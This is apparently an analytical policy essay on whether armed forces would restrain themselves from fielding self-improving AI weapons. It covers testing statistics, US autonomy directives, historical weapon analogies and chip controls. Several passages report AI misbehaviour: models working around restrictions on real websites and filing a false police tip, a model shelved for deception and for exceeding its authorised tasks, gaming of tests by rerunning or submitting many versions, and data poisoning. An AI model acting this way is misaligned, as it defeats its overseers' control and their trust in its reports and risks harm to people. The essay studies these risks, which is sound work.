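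This gives officers a selfish reason to refuse self-improving weapons, even without a treaty or trust in the enemy. The two-state game gives a rough idea of how much it might restrain them. In that game, an accident with probability p hurts both states equally. Suppose the user also runs an 8% risk of a failure that hurts only itself, such as an attack on its own troops, with a loss of 100. Deployment then carries an extra average loss of 8. State A would deploy first only if p were below 0.02, instead of 0.10. If State B had already deployed, A would follow only if p were below 0.12, instead of 0.20. Distrust of the weapon is therefore a stronger reason not to deploy first than not to follow a rival.

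No armed force has publicly accepted or rejected a self-improving weapon, so the evidence for this kind of restraint is indirect. It comes from published rules, officers' views on autonomy and the behaviour of civilian AI.

### What a test can prove

Suppose an army will accept a drone only if it attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 2,995. So about 3,000 trials without a failure give the army 95% confidence that the rate is below its limit. If one trial fails, the army needs about 4,740 in total. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

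The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real missions and that the drone stays the same. Field learning breaks the last assumption. Some of the old evidence may still apply after a small change, but it is hard to tell which changes to a neural network are small. Training on new examples can damage performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A drone that learns to find tanks in snow may get worse at telling a tank from a lorry. If one update in a hundred does serious damage and nobody retests, the chance of at least one damaging update reaches 50% after 69 updates.

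The enemy can also influence what the weapon learns. A weapon that learns on the battlefield gets part of its training data from the people it is meant to kill, who have good reason to supply misleading examples. Engineers call the deliberate manipulation of training data "data poisoning."

A system that designs its own successors could also get an unreliable version through testing by submitting many. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is slightly too unreliable for the army, but it has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the system submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The models in Epoch AI's experiment did something similar when they repeated training runs until one scored better by chance. Testers would have to count every version the system tried, including those it discarded before submission.

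### Testing and approval in the United States

The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets up two kinds of check.

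The first is testing, which applies to autonomous weapons and also to semi-autonomous ones, whose operators select the targets. The second is approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. This applies only to autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treat changes to a weapon differently:

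| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after a change | A repeat of earlier software tests after any change, to confirm that critical safety features still work | "Appropriate" tests, as the Pentagon's head of operational testing directs, with the same aim |
| New senior approval | No explicit rule for new versions of an approved weapon | Required if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved |
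| Speed of reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that people can reprogram the system quickly |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Available, except for the legal review | Available, with no stated exception for the legal review |

The 2023 version of the directive gives testers more discretion and puts more weight on fast updates. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, describes it as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch, in *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having a process but calls the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

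Retraining fits these rules fairly well, because testers can examine each new version before anyone uses it. A weapon that learns in the field changes before anyone can test the new version. The directive does not explicitly forbid field learning, but the duty to retest would be hard to meet if that learning could affect the weapon's safety, unless its makers had already tested the full range of what it might learn.

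The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds detailed procedures for testing AI. Testers must record when, how and how often a model trains, including whether it trains during the tests. They must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and expand it over time. Once the weapon is in service, they must watch for changes in the incoming data and be able to restore an earlier version. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

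The manual allows for systems that keep learning, since it tells testers to describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior". Yet it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, is an obvious way for a drone to learn tactics, and generative AI includes the language models that write attack code. The exclusion does not ban either technique, but it leaves the manual with no procedure for testing the systems most likely to improve themselves.

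### Whether every retraining needs a new approval

In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described a gap in the directive before its last update. The directive did not make clear whether an autonomous weapon must go through senior review again each time engineers retrain its model. The review was already so demanding that no part of the department had yet attempted it. Repeating it for every update could make it impossible to pass, but a model that was never retrained would perform worse as the battlefield changed.

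Allen proposed that officials approve the update process as well as the weapon. They would examine how engineers collect new training data and test each new version, and would specify in advance which new features would require another review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates.

The 2023 directive narrowed the gap with its rule about versions that "substantially differ". Retraining a model on newer pictures of the same tanks probably falls within an existing approval, while adding a new kind of target probably does not. The comparison is with the version that officials approved, so small nightly changes should trigger a review if they eventually add up to a large change. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and somebody has to measure the difference.

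Allen's proposal suits overnight retraining and would also suit a guarded laboratory that releases products that no longer change. It works less well for systems that modify themselves more extensively. If a drone learns in flight, approving the process means approving versions that nobody has seen. A system that rewrites its own training method would change the process that officials had approved.

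### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers who review weapons face the same difficulty. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules, which the Department of Defense extended in 2023 to cover modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

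A lawyer reviewing a new bullet can rely on its design and on measurements of the wounds it causes. With an autonomous weapon, much depends on whether it can tell soldiers from civilians in the places where commanders will use it, which the lawyer needs test results to judge. If the weapon later learns to treat a group of people around a parked vehicle as a sign of a military target, it is materially different from the one the lawyer approved.

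Lawyers could in principle review a nightly update if engineers gave them test results by morning. They cannot review a change that takes effect in flight, so they would have to approve in advance the limits on what the weapon could learn. Testers would first have to show that nothing it could learn within those limits would make its use unlawful, which is much harder than showing that one version performed well.

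A waiver can also weaken legal review. The 2012 waiver allowed officials to skip the senior approval process in urgent cases but expressly kept the legal review. The 2023 waiver contains no such exception. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, but under this waiver senior officials might no longer have to confirm that a review has been done before a weapon goes into use.

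### Surprises inside AI companies

An army could accept fewer trials if developers could reliably predict how a changed system would behave. Recent experience at the leading AI companies suggests that they cannot. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police complained that two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

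OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' September account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

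The Axios report is mainly evidence of what employees believe. The other two cases concern observed behaviour, though neither involved a model that had changed itself. Both involved general-purpose agents, which can behave unexpectedly in far more ways than a drone's image-recognition model can, so they are more relevant to cyber agents than to most physical weapons.

The shelved model also supports the view that self-interest can lead to restraint. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release it but held it back because of test results. The restraint lasted only until the company had a version it considered acceptable, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. An armed force might likewise reject one self-improving weapon and accept the next.

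### What officers and project staff report

Officers' trust in AI depends heavily on how they would use it. *Trust but Verify* (2024) reports a survey by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, of officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts. He varied the features of imaginary AI systems and asked the officers how far they would trust each one. Their trust depended on the system's technical features, expected effectiveness and oversight, and human supervision tended to raise it. Officers who want supervision of a fixed system would probably want at least as much for one that changes itself, but this is an inference from a survey about AI in general.

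Some officers have been more cautious than the rules required. In 2021, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, which he believed was well within existing policy. That same year, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that the Pentagon's rules required a human in the loop, although CSIS points out that they did not. These are only two officers, and both spoke before the war in Ukraine made autonomous drones more attractive.

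Somebody must also notice that a system has changed before distrust can restrain an armed force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

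The ten projects are among more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so these figures cannot be applied to the whole department. The staff shortage is a firmer finding. The group that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026. The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

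### Faster tests and fixed limits

Automation could make retesting much faster, and the Department of Defense tells testers to automate as much as possible. At 20 live flights a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. If a simulated mission takes ten seconds, 100 processors can run 3,000 of them in five minutes, so the full set could easily fit into an overnight update.

Testers also do not have to repeat every trial to catch a gross error. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, a test of 60 missions has a 95% chance of revealing a failure. If the rate rises only to 1 in 200, which is five times the army's limit, the same test has a 26% chance of revealing one.

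Simulations have a more basic weakness, which is that they contain only the conditions somebody thought to include. A drone would learn in flight mainly to cope with jamming or decoys its makers had not foreseen, and the simulator would not include those. Automated testing therefore weakens the objection to frequent retraining much more than the objection to learning in the field.

Engineers could also surround the learning software with fixed software that it cannot alter. This outer layer might keep the drone within a set area, end the mission after 30 minutes and obey an order to stop. Testers would need to check it thoroughly only once, provided the learning software could not find a way around it. The current directive already requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that commanders intend, or else break off or ask an operator. A fixed boundary would be reassuring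 over open sea, where there may be only warships to hit, but less useful over a town, where the drone could choose the wrong target within the permitted area.

A third possibility is to let only part of the weapon learn. A drone might learn new ways to switch radio frequencies or navigate without satellites while its target recognition stays fixed. As CSIS explains, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon concerns only the selection and engagement of targets, so learning to navigate would not bring a drone under senior review. Testers would still have to check that the change had not damaged anything else. Officers would probably accept this limited form of field learning first, because it addresses jamming without changing what the drone may attack.

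### When the risk is worth taking

Commanders accept imperfect weapons. The current directive defines the goal as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A weapon that fails to work also gets people killed, because the enemy gun it should have destroyed keeps firing.

Suppose that, under heavy jamming, a drone with frozen software hits its target 20% of the time, while a drone that keeps learning hits it 60% of the time but attacks its own side 1% of the time. For every 100 drones sent, learning would add about 40 hits and one attack on friendly troops. Many commanders would refuse that trade if their soldiers were close to the target. At an airfield 500 kilometres behind enemy lines, there are no friendly troops to hit, and the main remaining danger is to civilians. A commander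 who cares little about them would have almost no reason to refuse.

Self-interest therefore protects a country's own forces much better than it protects anyone else. This restraint is strongest near the front line and in complex operations, and weakest for long-range attacks with cheap, expendable weapons. In many campaigns, updating a weapon overnight would also achieve most of the extra hits expected from one that changes itself, without the new risk.

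### When political leaders want speed

Officers may not have the final say. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up AI adoption that also revoked some Biden-era restrictions. The memorandum still requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

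The order to rewrite the directive alarmed Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to Hegseth about the risk to US troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. A release from his U.S. Senate office lists friendly fire among his questions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also objected to the short timetable. His letter is a political version of the control argument, since it treats careful testing as protection for American soldiers.

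The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the directive's 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. A future version could loosen them, but Congress could also make them harder to change. NOTUS reports that a Senate defence bill on autonomous weapons, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would put some of the directive's testing requirements into law.

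Armed forces already face political pressure to adapt faster. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission includes helping the forces to "operationalize adaptation". That phrase may just mean that people will update drones more quickly. Even so, a headquarters judged on speed has less reason to wait for more trials.

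Leaders can also use the existing rules to overrule cautious officials. The deputy defence secretary may waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need, which would arise often in a losing war. Some weapons may avoid the approval process without a waiver. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy limit how troops use them. A change of orders could remove the operator's role in these weapons without any new hardware or software.

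Leaders can order a weapon more easily than they can make soldiers rely on it. Troops who have seen a drone turn back towards them will find reasons not to use it. But this informal resistance takes time to develop and depends on failures that soldiers can see. Most of the public evidence about rules and attitudes is American. China and Russia publish much less about how they test weapons, so it is hard to judge whether their officers could stop a leader who wanted to use a weapon that changes itself.

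### Looser standards for cyber tools

The control argument is weakest for cyber attack, where self-improvement is likely to appear first. Directive 3000.09 has excluded autonomous cyber systems since 2012, so its requirements for retesting and senior approval do not apply to them. The testing manual excludes generative AI, on which most current cyber agents depend. Cyber operations have their own approval procedures, but these are largely classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require new tests after an agent rewrites its tools.

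The looser standards make practical sense because a failed intrusion rarely kills anyone. Agencies can also learn more from rehearsals, since a copy of the target's software resembles the original more closely than most simulated battlefields resemble real ones. No army would accept a shell that exploded in the gun one time in ten, but an agency might reasonably accept an intrusion tool that failed that often.

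How badly a cyber agent fails may matter more than how often. An agent that fails to break into a network wastes some of its owner's time and perhaps reveals a method. One that spreads to the wrong networks could shut down hospitals abroad or come back and damage its owner's systems. Sixty successful trials, or even 3,000, would do little to rule out such an event if it were rare enough. An agency worried about its own networks would have a selfish reason to limit how far the agent could spread and how much of its own code it could change. It would have much less reason to worry if the target were a single isolated network.

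## What earlier hard-to-control weapons show

If officers' distrust of unpredictable weapons is a real restraint, it should show in how armed forces treated such weapons in the past. None of those weapons improved itself, so the comparison is only an analogy. The five cases here are biological weapons, poison gas, submarines sent against merchant ships, and the computer programs Stuxnet and NotPetya. States gave up some of these and used others despite promising not to.

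### Biological weapons

A commander who releases a contagious disease cannot call it back, and it may reach his own troops or a neutral country. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced U.S. biological weapons, saying they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". On the same day he promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, and it kept its stocks. He thus put stricter limits on the less controllable weapon, as one would expect if the control argument is right.

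The United States also lost little by giving up biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and officials worried that further research would show poorer countries how to make a weapon of mass destruction cheaply.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. An assurance game fails in this way, because each side will comply only if it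 expects the other to.

The Soviet Union had biological weapons but is not known to have used them in war, so the difficulty of controlling them may have discouraged their use, though not their possession. Japan spread plague and cholera in China during the Second World War. By some accounts, thousands of Japanese soldiers fell ill in 1942 after entering areas their own side had contaminated. Japan still continued the programme until 1945.

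### Poison gas

Germany opened large-scale gas warfare in April 1915, although it had accepted a ban on asphyxiating shells in 1899. Gas was hard to control at first. At Loos that September, the wind blew British chlorine back over British trenches. The armies responded to this problem by putting gas into artillery shells and issuing better masks, and they kept using gas until the war ended in 1918. By then it had killed about 90,000 people.

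The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it when the Second World War began. Both still expected gas attacks and prepared for them, but neither used gas on the battlefield. They held back despite several accidents that could have ended their restraint. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how Polish troops defending a bridge in 1939 killed several German soldiers with mustard gas. German commanders chose to assume that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.

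In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs at Bari, Italy. Some 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers and sailors, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news, and when it became clear the secret would not last, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

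Germany did not use gas warfare even in the last weeks of World War II, when its leaders had little left to lose. This counts against the argument that a desperate leader will use any weapon available. But Legro cites one historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks and that officers did not carry them out. If so, the restraint came from the officers, and it would be absent if a weapon needed few people to launch it.

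Other states did use gas, including Italy in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. After a large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, the political scientist Richard Price (2013) argued that the reaction to it had strengthened the prohibition, since both sides denied responsibility and Syria agreed to join the treaty against chemical weapons. International investigators later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The denials are good evidence that governments knew of the prohibition, but weaker evidence that it restrained them.

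### Submarines against merchant ships

With submarines, the main difficulty was keeping captains, and then governments, within the rules rather than controlling the weapon itself, because a captain can choose his target. In 1936 the major powers reaffirmed that a submarine must get the people on a merchant or passenger ship to safety before sinking it. Obeying this rule exposed the submarine to attack by aircraft and other ships. Even so, Hitler wanted his captains to obey it, because unrestricted attacks had helped to bring the United States into the First World War.

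On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. By October Germany was attacking most British merchant shipping without restriction. Britain did the same to German shipping from the spring of 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

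Legro doubts that the sinking of the *Athenia* was simply bad luck. The evening was clear, the captain had orders to respect the rules, and nothing suggests that he thought the liner had seen him. But the German submarine force had trained its crews to be aggressive and to attack trade, and explained the procedures for sparing civilian ships only on the eve of war. British submariners, whose navy saw submarines as weapons against warships, let the German liner *Bremen* pass. Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as deliberate and took defensive measures, which German submariners cited when they asked for the rules to be lifted.

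The lesson for AI is more about training than technology. If developers train a system for months to find and destroy targets, then restrict it with a few late instructions, it may behave much as U-30 did. If the analogy holds, one such incident could also remove a restraint that both governments wanted to keep.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted to it. Its makers designed it to do damage only where it found equipment like that at Natanz, and to stop spreading after a set date. It still reached roughly 100,000 computers in many countries, where it did very little known harm.

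Stuxnet's makers kept control of the damage it did but lost control of its spread. The spread helped expose the operation and let analysts around the world study the program. Outside experts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, which it soon replaced. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, and US officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

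The attackers who released NotPetya controlled neither its damage nor its spread. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid the program in updates to Ukrainian tax software, which about 80% of the country's businesses used (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021, *NotPetya*). It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not have recovered their data by paying. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. It paralysed 17 of the 76 ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk recovered that quickly partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one essential server offline before NotPetya could reach it.

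Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected the losses that eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported:

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million |
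| Nuance | Speech software for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

These losses come to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much, because the companies could not deliver. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Even an attacker who had predicted every infected company would not have foreseen most of the damage.

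Estimates of the total damage are less certain. Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House figure of $10 billion and put Merck's loss at $870 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, which leaves 20% for other countries. The eight companies' direct losses would be 18% of $10 billion, which fits that estimate if the White House figure excludes customers' losses. However, ESET may have counted infected computers rather than financial losses.

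NotPetya also infected two Russian state-controlled companies, the oil producer Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been hit too. Crosignani and colleagues describe the spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent, while Steinberg and colleagues think Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business there. Both could be partly right, because an attacker can intend some foreign damage and misjudge how much. Either way, the prospect of harm at home did not stop the attack.

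The attackers faced little punishment. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. A White House statement called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised international consequences, which included sanctions. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, but none has stood trial in the United States. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of its destructive programs stayed within Ukrainian networks. Its hackers may have learned to be more careful, or they may have had narrower aims. Even then, an attack on a satellite company cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines.

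One component of NotPetya was an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years, until a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Criminals and spies had copies within weeks. A state can thus lose control of a cyber weapon through theft, even if it never lost track of the weapon while using it.

### Four explanations for restraint

Writers on these cases disagree about why states held back. They emphasise military utility, fear of retaliation, the culture of armed forces, or taboo.

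| Case | Could the user control the effects? | Who held back, and who did not | What explains it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hardly, if the disease was contagious | The United States gave them up, the Soviet Union built them secretly, and Japan used them | Low value to a state with nuclear weapons, and poor control |
| Poison gas | Partly, and better with practice | Britain and Germany held back in 1939–45, while Italy, Japan and Iraq did not | Fear of retaliation, reinforced by stigma and officers' dislike |
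| Submarines against merchant ships | Yes, but not the enemy's reaction | Britain held back for some months, Germany for weeks, and the United States not at all | High military value, with naval culture affecting the timing |
| Stuxnet | The damage, but not the spread | Its makers attacked but limited the damage | Probably a wish for secrecy and for few side effects |
| NotPetya | No | Its makers used it with few limits | Low expected cost to the attacker |

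Military utility explains a good deal about which restraints held. Submarines could starve an island of supplies, and the rules that protected merchant ships collapsed. Gas slowed the fast-moving attacks that German generals favoured, and contagious disease acts too slowly and unpredictably to support a battle. But not all officers thought gas was useless. A British review in 1939 forecast a larger part for chemical troops than in the previous war. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that American forces could have used gas very effectively against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Utility also does not explain why German submarines broke the rules so early. Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines in 1939, while their commander thought he needed 300, so it gained little by starting at once.

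Fear of retaliation fits the pattern of gas use after 1918, when Italy, Japan and Iraq all used gas on enemies with little or no ability to reply in kind. In 1942 Britain ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks in China, partly because it feared for India, which was vulnerable. Yet Legro adds that the British chiefs of staff refused to accept the evidence even in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Price and Tannenwald list several other wars, including those in Korea and Indochina, in which a state had no reason to fear chemical retaliation and still did not use chemical weapons. Fear may therefore have been enough to prevent the use of gas in many cases, but it was not always necessary.

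Legro prefers an explanation based on organisational culture, meaning an armed force's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. An armed force prepares for the methods it believes in, and treats an enemy's accidental use of them as a reason to escalate. It tends to excuse accidents involving methods it dislikes. In August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London. Britain, whose air force believed in strategic bombing, sent about 100 aircraft to Berlin the next day. But Britain covered up the far deadlier release of gas at Bari.

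In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro extends the inquiry from accidents to why enemies who were trying to destroy each other kept some agreements. He tests military culture against three rival explanations on seven incidents from the Second World War. By his own scoring, culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes. The traditional view that armed forces favour escalation predicts three, while the chaos of battle and the fear of surprise attack predict two each, with one incident unclear. This is an impressive result, but Legro knew how each incident had ended when he judged the cultures, and all seven involve the same two countries in one war. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness, since German officers disliked gas largely because it did not suit their plans. His best evidence that culture matters independently is that the Royal Air Force kept its faith in high explosives even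 while its bombing campaign was failing.

Taboo theory tries to explain why people treat some weapons as unthinkable when others kill just as many. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines a taboo as a belief that an act is forbidden, not just the fact that nobody commits it. She points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the decade after 1945, when the Soviet Union could hardly have retaliated, or later in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did not use them against Argentina, nor did the Soviet Union use them in Afghanistan. Tannenwald argues that material reasons alone cannot explain this restraint, though she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it.

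The taboo against gas grew partly by chance. Delegates accepted the 1899 ban on asphyxiating shells because no such shells existed and few thought the ban mattered. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas-warfare officers seeking budgets exaggerated the power of gas, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. At a conference in 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition. Price and Tannenwald argue that each later ban gained acceptance because it seemed only to repeat an earlier one.

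A taboo can also fail to protect people whom an attacker considers uncivilized. Italy justified its use of gas against Ethiopia by saying that the country was not "worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Prejudice and the lack of any chemical threat from Ethiopia both made Italy more likely to use gas, so it is difficult to tell how much each mattered.

For self-improving systems, taboo is the weakest of the four restraints at present. Nuclear weapons had no taboo in 1945, when the general in charge of building them wanted to drop as many on Japan as were ready, and the stigma developed over the following years. Organizational culture could matter sooner, but its effect differs between organizations in the same country. Compared with a nuclear force that has spent decades preventing accidents, a drone command or cyber agency that leaders judge by speed is more likely to excuse its own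 system's failures and to interpret a rival's as attacks.

Tannenwald also describes how condemning nuclear weapons made other very destructive weapons seem more acceptable. A stigma against weapons that change themselves in the field could likewise make it seem responsible to use self-improving AI in a guarded laboratory to design weapons that don't change once deployed.

### How far each analogy holds

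A self-improving cyber agent resembles a pathogen in that it could spread without permission and change as it spread. Unlike a pathogen, it might follow instructions, and engineers might be able to limit where it runs and switch it off. A state that believed it had this control would have less reason to renounce such agents than Nixon had to renounce biological weapons. If that belief was wrong, the result could be worse than with a pathogen, because an agent could change itself to get around whatever was stopping it.

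Self-improving AI also differs from biological weapons in its peacetime uses. Biological research produces vaccines, but a country can have excellent medicine without ever making a weapon agent in bulk. With self-improving AI, the same systems would be useful for both commerce and attack, so a state would probably have the capability before it decided anything about weapons. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme behind medical research, and it would be even easier to hide a weapons programme inside an AI company.

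The history of gas is most relevant to physical weapons such as learning drones. It suggests that armies with a strong military reason to use a weapon will work on controlling it until they find the risk tolerable, as they did with gas between Loos and 1918. They may still stop using it later if other weapons, such as drones with frozen but frequently updated software, work better.

Submarines are a useful comparison for how states might compete over self-improving AI, though not for the problem of controlling it. States are unlikely to keep following a rule that puts them at a disadvantage when the weapon it restricts might decide the war. The comparison applies only if self-improvement turns out to be about as valuable as a submarine attack on a country's food supply, which nobody has shown.

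The two computer programs, Stuxnet and NotPetya, are the closest match to a self-improving agent because it would operate in the same networks. Stuxnet gives some grounds for hope, since its makers did extra work to limit the harm. Those limits held partly because the code stayed the same wherever it spread. An agent able to rewrite itself might remove or damage such limits, perhaps without anyone intending it. NotPetya is the strongest single piece of historical evidence that poor control will not stop every state, because a military intelligence service released it without being able to contain it, for a purpose well short of national survival.

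### The cases nobody recorded

Historians know far more about weapons that states used than about those they considered and rejected, so restraint can look rarer than it was. Suppose ten governments each had the chance to use a hard-to-control weapon, and two did. If historians learned of both uses but only two of the eight refusals, refusals would make up half of the known cases, although the true share was 80 percent.

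Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. A researcher who counted biological weapons programmes in 1978 would probably have listed the Soviet Union among the states that had given them up. Even the deaths at Sverdlovsk a year later did not settle the question for outsiders. The British and American governments suppressed reports of gas incidents during the war, and historians know of them because archives later opened. Most comparable records on cyber operations are still classified.

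Long periods without use are weaker evidence than they seem. As Tannenwald notes, it is very hard to establish why something did not happen, and the years without nuclear war were also years without direct war between the major powers. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been 3.6% in every year since 1945, and the years were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without any. Over thirty more years, the same yearly risk would give a 67% chance of at least one use. The real risk may be much lower, but we cannot prove that from eighty-one years without nuclear use, and self-improving weapons have no such record.

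## Access controls: who can obtain such a system

Access controls limit who can obtain or run a capable system, so they apply earlier than military caution, habit and stigma, which can restrain only an actor that already has a weapon. An actor that wants a self-improving system for attack needs chips to train one. If it cannot get enough chips, it can try to steal a finished model, rent one on the developer's terms, or download one that somebody has published. The companies that build the best systems may never release them.

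These obstacles affect four kinds of actor differently. A state that hosts a leading developer, as the United States does, can buy the developer's models or put pressure on it. A rival state such as China has strong AI companies of its own. Weaker states have little AI industry, but they have budgets and intelligence services. Non-state groups, such as ransomware gangs and insurgents, usually have less of both. The evidence on access is fairly direct, since researchers have counted chips and tested models, and courts have ruled on one company's refusal to supply its government. But this evidence concerns general-purpose models rather than self-improving weapons.

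### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such chips to uranium, which states controlled to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It calls for governments to track chip inventories, monitor shipments and require firmware that reveals a chip's location.

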